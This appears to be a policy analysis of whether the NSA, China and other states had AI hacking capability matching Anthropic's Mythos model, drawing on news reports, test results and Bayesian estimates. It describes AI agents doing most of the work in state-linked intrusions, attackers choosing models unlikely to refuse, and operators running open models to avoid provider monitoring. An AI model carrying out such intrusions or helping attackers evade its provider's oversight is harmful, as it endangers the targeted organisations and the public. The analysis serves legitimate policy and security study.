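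If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, the Chinese state could have gathered 100,000 good chips, but only by taking them from companies that were already short of them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* finds from procurement documents that China's military was instead buying models, some of them trained on American chips or distilled from American models. In April, Lohn (2026) testified to an American commission on China that to learn what Mythos could do, China would "have to steal it". He evidently did not think China had an equivalent, though he offered no evidence about secret programmes.

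### Adapting a model instead of training one

These obstacles apply to a state that trains a frontier model from scratch. A state could instead take an existing model, train it further on hacking problems, and give it good tools. If the extra training used 1,000 chips for three months at $2 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $4.4 million. Ten such attempts would cost $44 million, less than 0.1% of the National Intelligence Program's budget. A site with 1,000 chips needs about as much cooling as a supermarket, so none of the methods described above would reliably find it.

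The best public example of a state paying for the tools is the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, ran the contest for two years and held the final in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The systems relied largely on commercial language models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supported the contest. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software. An average task cost about $152, and the contest's prizes totalled $29.5 million, about 0.3 percent of the imagined $10 billion programme.

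DARPA's contest is good evidence that, months before Mythos Preview, a state could have found flaws automatically and at low cost using models that anyone could rent. This fits AISLE's argument that much of the skill lies in the system around the model. But the teams only had to show that an input triggered a flaw. They did not have to build a working exploit, which is where Mythos Preview improved most on earlier models. DARPA also had the teams publish their systems, so other countries could copy most of what the United States gained from the contest.

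How far adaptation could go depends on the model a state starts with. AISI found that through most of 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and Ho put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Added together, these figures suggest that an agency working on a downloaded model would have had to make up 13 to 17 months of general progress itself. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the adapted model would have had to handle tasks roughly seven to twelve times as long as the original could. The sum is rough because the two gaps come from different tests, but tools and extra training would have had to produce a large improvement.

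Unlike DARPA's contestants, an agency could train the model on exploits that have never been public and have its own experts correct the model's mistakes and finish attacks the model could not. The expert help might matter most, because a model that finds flaws cheaply is more useful to an organisation that already employs people who can exploit them. With these advantages, an agency could have come close to matching the results of Anthropic's model on chosen targets with a weaker model, though probably not at the speed or cost that Anthropic reported.

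China could have done this about as easily as the United States. It lacked the chips to match the largest training runs, but it had far more than 1,000 chips, and Chinese companies were publishing some of the best models to start from.

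## What American and allied agencies are known to have

Most public reporting on AI hacking at American and allied agencies concerns models that companies built and the agencies wanted to use. In the best-documented case, the NSA was using a model from a company that its parent department was trying to shut out.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic sued, and by June two courts had issued contradictory rulings.

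On April 19 Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway. One of the sources said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and neither the NSA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responded. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

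It was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model. Most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. The NSA also protects classified networks, so it had the same reason to look for flaws. The April report is not evidence that the agency was using the model to attack anyone.

Access within the government was uneven. CISA did not have Mythos two weeks after its announcement, although Anthropic had briefed the agency, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly trying the model out. The White House was negotiating wider use across the government. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security.

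The White House also rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. They evidently considered time on Mythos scarce, which would be a little odd if the government had its own equivalent, though few of these officials would have known about a secret one.

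The claim that the NSA used Mythos is well supported. The first report relied on only two unnamed sources, but several other news organisations later reported the same, and in August the agency's deputy director said publicly that it wanted access to every model. Reports about how the agency used Mythos are much less certain.

### Offensive operations and the loss of access

In early June the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the arrangement, reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. The sources said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the engineers were helping to customise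 the model for "specialized applications".

The sources did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations. Neither summary includes a specific target or result. The report is therefore better evidence that the NSA was preparing Mythos for use in attacks than that the model had improved any attacks.

The reported reason for the arrangement was that America's adversaries would surely use such models, so the United States needed to gain an advantage early. An agency that had owned an equally capable model for years would already have had that advantage.

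However, the NSA did not control its own access to Anthropic's models. After the government imposed export controls on the company's newest models on June 12, some of the agency's analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited by DiMolfetta. One of them said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older agreements. The agency's red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, had reportedly lost the model as well, because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing.

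ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the government lifted the block on June 26 for more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. If the NSA was among them, the interruption lasted two weeks at most.

The change could in principle have shown whether the NSA had an equal model, because without one the agency would have had to slow down or use weaker tools. DiMolfetta writes that the change could disrupt at least some of the NSA's work, but does not report whether it did. Even if the work had continued smoothly for the fortnight, the reason would have been unclear, because the agency may have kept Mythos Preview throughout.

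### The test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Banking Committee hearing on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

An unnamed American official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, reported in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing. The model found some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Economist's defence editor wrote that another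 unnamed official had told him Warner misunderstood the general.

A senator repeating a briefing could easily have confused finding flaws with breaking in. But officials also had good reason to play the matter down once the remark spread online. The Associated Press account does not settle whether Mythos, or people using it, later exploited the flaws.

The public does not know which systems the test covered, how serious the flaws were, or how much the testers helped. No one has said whether the model began with a login or the source code, either of which would have made its task much easier. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so an outsider would have to reach them before they could use any of these flaws.

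The test is still relevant to whether the NSA had an equal model. If so, the agency would have had strong reason to run it on America's most sensitive systems and fix the flaws it found. Mythos Preview found almost nothing in curl after other AI scanners had checked the code, and classified systems that had already been searched in a similar way should also have yielded little.

More than 100 security specialists told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, other commercial models might also have found the flaws in the classified systems. That would make the result a less impressive demonstration of Mythos but would strengthen the suspicion that the agencies had not searched those systems thoroughly with any such model.

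The test could have found these flaws even if an agency already had an equal model. The agencies may have known about the flaws and not yet repaired them, since old government systems are hard to change. An agency might also have kept a secret model for its attackers and not shared it with the people who defend other departments' networks. The test is therefore moderate evidence against an equal model, and it would be stronger evidence if the agencies disclosed how many of the flaws were new to them.

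### Access before release

President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the NSA a formal role in assessing new models. The order calls for a classified process to measure how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

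The Associated Press described this as access before public release, but the order counts from the release to trusted partners, which can come before the public release. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model in March, a month before the companies in Project Glasswing.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order says it creates no licensing requirement. Access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and use. The order therefore does not by itself entitle the NSA to use a company's unreleased model against foreign networks. The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary programme for testing models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

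A month's head start is small by the general pace of progress. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that the best models can handle grows by about 16 percent in 30 days. But when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, a month of searching with it can be valuable. Anthropic's small team found many of its first software flaws with Mythos within weeks. An agency with the same access could look for flaws before the makers of the affected software had the model, if the developer's conditions allowed it.

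Officials took a firmer line in August, when they called in executives from the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them that the government would review new models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The reviews were meant to stop anyone from using the models to make biological weapons, break into classified American systems or reach the networks that control nuclear weapons. The government was treating an AI break-in to classified systems as a real possibility, although Warner may have exaggerated what happened in the test.

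On December 6 VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He names neither the models nor his sources, so outsiders cannot check whether hacking ability was the reason for any delay. The denial Barrett reports covers only the pause in encryption research.

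If VandeHei is right, the NSA sees some of the most capable models before anyone else outside the companies does. It would have little reason to build an equally capable model just to find out what such models can do. It might still want one for operations, because a company can attach conditions to the use of its model or withdraw it.

### Britain and other allies

British access is easier to study because AISI publishes many of its results. AISI tested Mythos Preview before release and found that it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking problems, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also planned harder network simulations with active defenders and monitoring.

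The results reach GCHQ through its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI says it works with the centre, which turns such findings into advice for businesses. This is good evidence that British officials understand what the models can do, but it does not show that GCHQ's own hackers can use Mythos against foreign targets.

Britain's access also depended on Anthropic. The company released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without submitting it to AISI first, although it gave similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, did not have the model either.

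Something similar had already happened to the EU in June. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered it access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later when the American export controls took effect. The order covered access by any foreign national, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains, so allies were not exempt.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more such refusals. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. His forecast may be too pessimistic, since AISI's tests also help the companies, but two interruptions in four months support his general point.

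Building a British equivalent is hardly a realistic alternative. In a University of Surrey white paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski argue that competing directly with the United States and China is all but impossible because of the money, infrastructure and talent those countries have invested. They recommend running frontier models on local computers instead, to protect against a "foreign kill switch". They don't claim to know about secret programmes, but the costs worked out earlier also make a secret British frontier model very unlikely.

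The NSA may share some of what it gains with its Five Eyes partners, as it does with much of its other work. Even without the model, Britain could then benefit from flaws that Mythos found, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

### How much the reliance on outside models shows

An agency with its own model as good as a supplier's would have less need for the supplier's, but might still use it. Two models trained on different data may find different flaws, so a second could be worth having even if it were no better. Agencies also restrict knowledge of sensitive programmes to a few people, so most NSA analysts would not know about a secret model and would ask for Mythos.

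Bayes' rule shows how much these possibilities matter. Suppose that, before hearing about the NSA's use of Mythos, a reader gives a 30 percent chance to the claim that the agency has a secret equal model. The reader thinks the observed reliance on outside models would be 30 percent likely if the secret model exists and 90 percent likely if it does not. The odds are then

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.30}{0.90}=\frac{1}{7}$$

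Odds of one to seven are a probability of 12.5 percent, which makes the secret model less than half as likely as before. All these inputs are illustrative. The next table shows how the answer changes when two of them vary and the 90 percent figure for an agency without a secret model stays fixed.

| Initial chance of a secret equal model | Reliance 10% likely if it exists | 30% likely | 60% likely | 90% likely |
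|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 22% | 30% |
| 60% | 14% | 33% | 50% | 60% |

In the last column, the agency is equally likely to rely on outside models whether or not it has its own, so the evidence doesn't change the estimate. The 90 percent figure matters less. It may be too high, because the blacklisting could have kept even an agency without its own model away from Anthropic, but lowering it to 70 percent raises the 12.5 percent result only to 15.5 percent.

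The initial chance is harder to defend. Ten percent seems more reasonable than 30, because an agency would have had to gather so many chips so early to match Mythos Preview. Starting from 10 percent lowers the result to about 4 percent. Someone who thinks the NSA has a long record of secretly being ahead of public research could start much higher and still find a secret model plausible afterwards.

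The right column of the table depends on which behaviour is meant. Since June the executive order has given the NSA the job of assessing frontier models, so it would want access to all of them even if it had a better one. The deputy director's remark in August is therefore almost no evidence of whether it does. The agency's use of Anthropic engineers is much better evidence. Letting a blacklisted supplier's staff into a secretive agency to adapt their model for attacks creates political and security problems, and an agency with its own equivalent would have had little reason to accept them. For that behaviour, 30 percent seems fair and perhaps generous.

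The report about the engineers is based on unnamed sources, but the calculation treats the NSA's reliance on outside models as certain. With the original inputs, if the NSA did not rely on outside models, the chance that it had its own would be 75 percent, because an agency without one would nearly always be using somebody else's. For a reader who is only 90 percent sure that the NSA relies on outside models, the chance is therefore about 19 percent, the average of 12.5 and 75 percent weighted nine to one.

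The classified-systems test brings the estimate back down. If the NSA already having an equal model would have halved Mythos's chance of finding new flaws in those systems, the estimate would fall from 12.5 percent to about 7 percent. VandeHei's remark that some of the NSA's best tools "have long been highly classified" raises it very little, since the same would be true of an agency with excellent human hackers and no frontier model.

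The same evidence is almost no help in judging whether the NSA had adapted a weaker model to its own needs. An agency with a modified open-weight model would still want Mythos, because Mythos would be better at building exploits. If the NSA's observed reliance on Mythos were 85 percent likely with an adapted model and 90 percent likely without one, a reader who initially put the chance of an adapted model at 50 percent would lower it only to about 49 percent.

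## What China and other rival states are known to have

The evidence about the tools China, Russia and North Korea have comes mainly from detected attacks, while most of the evidence about the NSA's tools comes from reports of what the agency wanted from AI companies. Detected attacks show only what a state's hackers used at the time, which may not be the best they had.

### The campaign run through Claude

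In November 2025, five months before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) lists technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets and says the hackers broke into several. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

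Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. At its peak, Claude sent thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could have matched. But Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

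The percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. An agent that runs 900 routine checks has done nearly all the work by that measure, even if a person made the most important choices by picking the target and deciding what to steal. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* reports that many people in the security industry were underwhelmed and complained that Anthropic gave too little detail to show what the AI had contributed.

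Anthropic was in a better position than most investigators to know what happened, because the hackers' requests went through its own service. But outsiders could not check its account, and a company benefits from reporting that its model is powerful and its monitoring works. CSIS, which doubts that autonomous attacks are common, still calls the disclosure "a genuinely significant development". The weakest part of the evidence is the handful of successful breaches, which cannot show how much the AI helped because nobody knows how many of the same 30 organisations a human team would have breached.

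### Attacks with freely available models

By the summer of 2026, hackers with suspected links to China could do similar work without an American company's model. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion into Taiwanese government networks that the security company Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days in early July, up to eight agents built from open-source parts mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not tell which model the agents ran on. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken in but did not say who was behind them, so the link to China is not officially confirmed.

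Lee also cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, which found that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of their work. The higher volume does not necessarily mean more successful attacks, since Taiwan counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against its government networks in 2025 and nearly all of them must have failed.

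Google has seen the same move towards agents. Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* reports that Google found China-linked hackers can now complete some campaigns in less than six hours. They also run open-source models where no AI company can watch them. Some groups use whatever models are available. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes one group, with signs of Chinese origin, that used an American and a Chinese model together.

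One case comes closer to what made Mythos Preview notable. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic, which disclosed the case, identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Martin does not connect the group to the Chinese state. But if two students and their associates could find new flaws this way, a well-funded agency surely could too, without needing a secret model.

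### The intrusions at the CIA and the FBI

On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of several recent breaches of government networks (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The hackers used Artex, a program that a Chinese engineer had released that summer as a tool for defenders. Artex directs AI agents through an intrusion but has no AI model of its own, so each user has to connect it to one.

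YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed an intrusion into an unclassified system that collects publicly available information for the CIA and other agencies. Some unclassified data got out. The Agriculture Department confirmed that a cyber threat had forced its farm payment applications offline. The FBI has not publicly confirmed the third reported breach, of its national crime database. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* called the systems classified in its headline, which contradicts the official account of the CIA system. The article notes that Reuters could not verify the New York Times report.

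No American agency has publicly blamed China. According to YAC News, the unnamed officials based their view on the use of Artex, other technical traces and the choice of targets. The use of Artex is not enough to identify the hackers. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and the North Korean group Onyx Sleet. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, found that activity on a server the hackers seemed to be renting matched the working day in China. However, Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines share that time zone, and careful hackers elsewhere could deliberately work those hours.

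The officials may have much better secret evidence. But in August the Justice Department had to correct an announcement that described the Senate and the Federal Reserve as victims of a different Chinese group, when they had only been targets. The Chinese embassy said it opposed "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China". Chinese involvement in the Artex breaches is likely but unproven, and nobody has said whether the suspects work for an intelligence service, the military or a contractor.

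Specialists agree that Artex is fast but doubt that its methods are inventive. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News that such tools "haven't come up with new types of vulnerabilities" (*What is ARTEX*, 2026). They do what people would do, but faster and against more targets. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI found some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Artex's activity is also conspicuous enough to trigger security alerts. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, told Nextgov/FCW that Artex users are "trading off on stealth" and on depth.

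Officials told the New York Times that Chinese operators do not usually succeed at so many break-ins at once. If the officials have identified the hackers correctly, this is good evidence that AI lets one group handle more targets. But it does little to show that China has its own Mythos, because Artex mostly relies on known flaws that owners have not patched.

The FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek Flash models on the Artex installations they controlled, because these models were capable enough, cheap and unlikely to refuse. Many attackers can evidently manage without the strongest model available. However, the finding covers criminals as well as spies, so it does not show which models Chinese intelligence prefers.

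### Why a state's hackers would use a rival's model

In 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude in a hacking campaign, shut down its accounts and disclosed the campaign publicly. Using Claude gave an American company a record of the operation, a risk the group could have avoided with an equally good private model. The campaign therefore suggests that this group had no comparable model at the time.

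A hacking group's tools may not show what the Chinese state has, because China gives much of its hacking to contractors. YAC News describes one, the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company, which according to the Justice Department had run hacking platforms for both the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military since at least 2018. A ministry with a secret model would have good reason to keep it from such firms. It might also save the model for the hardest targets, since every use risks exposing it, and let contractors attack everyone else with models they could rent.

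The known cases are also a biased sample, because AI companies can monitor their customers and American ones publish reports about misuse, but Lee notes that the companies behind Chinese models do not.

| Model the hackers used | Operations in a year | Chance that the public hears of each | Expected known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| American commercial model | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Downloaded open-weight model | 100 | 5% | 5 |
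| Secret state model | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |

In this example, American models appear in about four-fifths of the known cases but fewer than half of all operations. If the 20 operations with the secret model are independent, there is an 82 percent chance that the public hears of none of them. The lack of a known attack by a secret Chinese model is therefore very weak evidence that no such model exists. Estimates of what Chinese laboratories can build are more useful.

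### How far Chinese models lag

Most estimates compare the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, with the best closed American ones.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, spring 2026 | Chinese models in general | about 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models at hacking | 6 to 7 months |
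| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model in general | about 3 months |

The last figure comes from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models on a range of benchmarks. The lag in hacking looks longer than the general lag, but the estimates use different tests and dates, which may explain part of the difference.

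IAPS calculated in the spring that Chinese models could match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. Epoch AI's October estimate is roughly consistent with this, because it puts the best open models level with closed ones from March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models then, so a model that matches a typical American release from April may still be less capable than Mythos Preview.

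In *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, Mallett (2026) reported on June 30 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws. The article attributes this claim to unnamed researchers and mentions no test. AISI did test GLM-5.2, and its result suggests the model was behind Mythos. The lag AISI found, counted back from June, puts GLM-5.2 level with closed models from between November and February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

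Both could be partly right. AISLE's experiments suggested that weaker models come closest to the best ones at finding flaws, while AISI's tests cover a broader range of hacking skills. A fair comparison would give GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview the same unfamiliar programs, budget and tools, then count the real flaws, false alarms and working exploits. The later GLM-5.3 did build exploits in Epoch AI's Firefox test, though it started from fixes that were already public.

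China has at least the capability of its published models. A Chinese company may keep a better model to itself for a while, and the government may see it early. Martin notes that China requires AI services to pass a government security review before public release, which gives officials a chance of early access much like the NSA's. But to cancel out the whole lag, a company would have had to hold back a model for about half a year while its rivals were selling theirs. China's shortage of chips makes such a large hidden lead even less likely.

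The state could also train a model for its own purposes. Martin describes leaked documents that seem to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and possibly for training AI to support them. According to IAPS, such rehearsals could be valuable because they produce records of which routes through a network work and where attackers get stuck, and a model can learn from those records. If the documents are genuine, they are better evidence of a state programme than any of the attacks described above. But they would point to a specialised model built on an existing one, which needs far fewer chips than building a model like Mythos from scratch.

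### Copying American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

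Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Accounts differ on how much of China's progress it explains. One unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials have an interest in the first view because it supports tighter controls, and people close to the developers have an interest in the second.

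The dispute over distillation has limited bearing on the period before April 2026, because a company can only distil a model whose answers it can collect, and few organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Chinese developers could have learned a good deal from earlier Claude models, which anybody could pay to use, but those models were much worse at building exploits. Distillation therefore helps explain how China stayed only half a year behind, but not how it could have been level.

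A state that stole a model would avoid the delay and also gain skills that the model's owner had never shown to customers. On the same day as the Artex report, the Financial Times reported that the leading AI companies were at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND designed that level to stop criminal organisations and dishonest employees. Only the two higher levels are meant to stop a leading state's hackers.

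AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, RAND made its assessments without access to the company's systems, so RAND could have underestimated defences that Anthropic keeps secret. Morris reports that a Chinese-linked group has targeted confidential AI research in North America. None of these accounts describes the theft of a frontier model, but a thief would have good reason to keep it secret.

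### The rule on reporting flaws

China also has a source of zero-days that does not depend on any particular AI model. Since September 2021, its regulations have required makers of network products to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it. According to IAPS, the state then either passes these flaws to developers or keeps them for its own operations.

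The short deadline matters because a patch usually takes much longer. If a maker needs 60 days to fix a flaw and reports it on the second day, officials know about it for 58 days before customers can protect themselves. The officials still have to build an exploit and find a use for it, and the public does not know how often they do. The American process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret covers flaws that government agencies have found or bought, and it does not require private companies to report their own discoveries to the government.

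Better models make the Chinese rule more valuable to the state. Product makers that search their code with AI will find and report more flaws, so the ministry will learn of them even if the state has no good model of its own. But IAPS points out that if everybody searches the same code with similar models, others will find and fix the same flaws sooner, so each flaw will stay useful to the state for less time.

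This rule is one of the better arguments that China had roughly equal results before Mythos, at least against products whose makers are subject to the rule, but it isn't evidence that China had an equally capable model.

### The minister's warning

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen warned that "some countries and organizations" could now quickly find large numbers of flaws, combine them into attacks and complete complex hacking tasks, and he saw serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

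This could be read as an admission that China lacks such a model. Chen would be unlikely to call it a disruption if his own service had had one for years, and both of his examples were American products. His complaints about foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems" also suggest that China wants something it cannot get.

But Chen had reasons to write the article whether or not his ministry had a similar model. American models in American hands threaten Chinese networks even if China has equally good ones. A frightening foreign example also helps an official argue for stricter control over AI, more money or better domestic technology. His first concern was the political problem of people using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. He did not discuss China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies, so he could not have mentioned a Chinese equivalent.

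Chen's warning is only weak evidence that China had no equal model in April 2026. If a reader initially sees a 20 percent chance that China had one, and thinks Chen was 60 percent likely to publish such a warning if it did and 80 percent likely if it did not, the warning lowers that chance to about 16 percent. The lag of China's published models and its shortage of chips are much stronger evidence.

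### Russia, North Korea, Iran and Israel

Russia's best-known case is LAMEHUG, the AI-assisted malware in which CrowdStrike saw no real improvement. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, disclosed its use against Ukraine in July 2025 and attributed it, with only moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group Fancy Bear. LAMEHUG queries a language model while it gathers information on a victim's computer. CSIS suggests that its makers may have hoped to avoid detection this way. Axios mentions a November 2025 Google report about Russian military hackers who used AI to write malware scripts. This appears to be the same case, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL.

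LAMEHUG used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Russian military hackers were relying on a foreign model that anyone could download. Like the Chinese use of Claude, this shows what one group found convenient for one operation. None of the documented cases involves a Russian-built model, and they don't show what Russia's services may be developing in private.

North Korea's hackers use AI widely. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises a Microsoft study that placed North Korea's most active hacking groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. Three groups had reached the top stage, where AI supports their whole workflow, and none was still at the bottom. Microsoft found more than 100 decoy documents from one group, dozens of them produced within minutes of each other. It also concluded that people still direct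 the operations.

Much of North Korea's work with AI is fraud. CSIS describes North Koreans who use AI to invent identities, disguise themselves in video interviews and hold three or four remote jobs at once. It estimates that the country took about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. North Korea's success so far has come from applying ordinary commercial AI to old schemes, though it would clearly benefit from a model like Mythos.

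Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other government-backed hackers did, for tasks such as researching targets and writing deceptive messages. Google saw them become more productive but did not see them gain new abilities. The finding covers one American company's product and predates Mythos by more than a year, so it is a poor guide to what Iran can do now.

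Israel is an American ally, but it is included here because Lewis counts it among the leading cyber powers. Its record with Stuxnet and its commercial spyware industry make it quite believable that it could achieve equal results against selected targets. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been building a language model from intercepted Palestinian communications. The model was for analysing intelligence, and the report did not suggest that it could find software flaws or write exploits. The report does show that an intelligence agency was training a language model on secret data before the public knew, though at a far smaller scale than a frontier model.

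## What the answer changes for release, secrecy and disclosure

How a company or government should handle a model like Mythos depends partly on what rival states already have. One argument assumes that they have the capability:

1. Russia, China and other leading states can already do what the model can do.
2. Withholding the model therefore takes nothing from them and stops only weaker attackers, such as criminals.
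3. It also deprives defenders of a tool for finding their own flaws.

This favours a wide release. The opposing argument assumes that they do not have it:

1. The leading rivals cannot yet do what the model can do.
2. Releasing the model, or letting someone steal it, would give them that ability.
3. Keeping it secure would deny them the ability for long enough to matter.

Even if rivals have the capability, the case for release is weaker than it looks. Keeping the capability from criminals is still very valuable, and Lewis expects the main harm to come from crime. Defenders may also lose less if a model is withheld than the case for release assumes. Mythos Preview's biggest improvement over earlier models was in building exploits, whereas defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws. Anthropic wrote in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. A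 working exploit can help a defender show that a repair is urgent, but attackers need one far more.

The case for withholding a model depends on whether "release" means publishing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, or only selling access. If a company publishes the weights, a rival can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. If the company only sells access, it can refuse requests and close accounts. These controls are imperfect, as the Chinese campaign run through Claude showed, but Anthropic was able to end that campaign.

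Both arguments also change with the sense in which a rival is "equivalent".

| What the rival has | What withholding the model still denies it | What theft would add |
|---|---|---|
| Equal results | Speed, low cost and breadth | Cheap attacks on many more targets |
| Equal model | Almost nothing | Perhaps some flaws its own model misses |
| Early access | Further use, if the company ends the access | Use that nobody can withdraw |
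| Copied capability | The remaining lead of the best models | An end to that lag |

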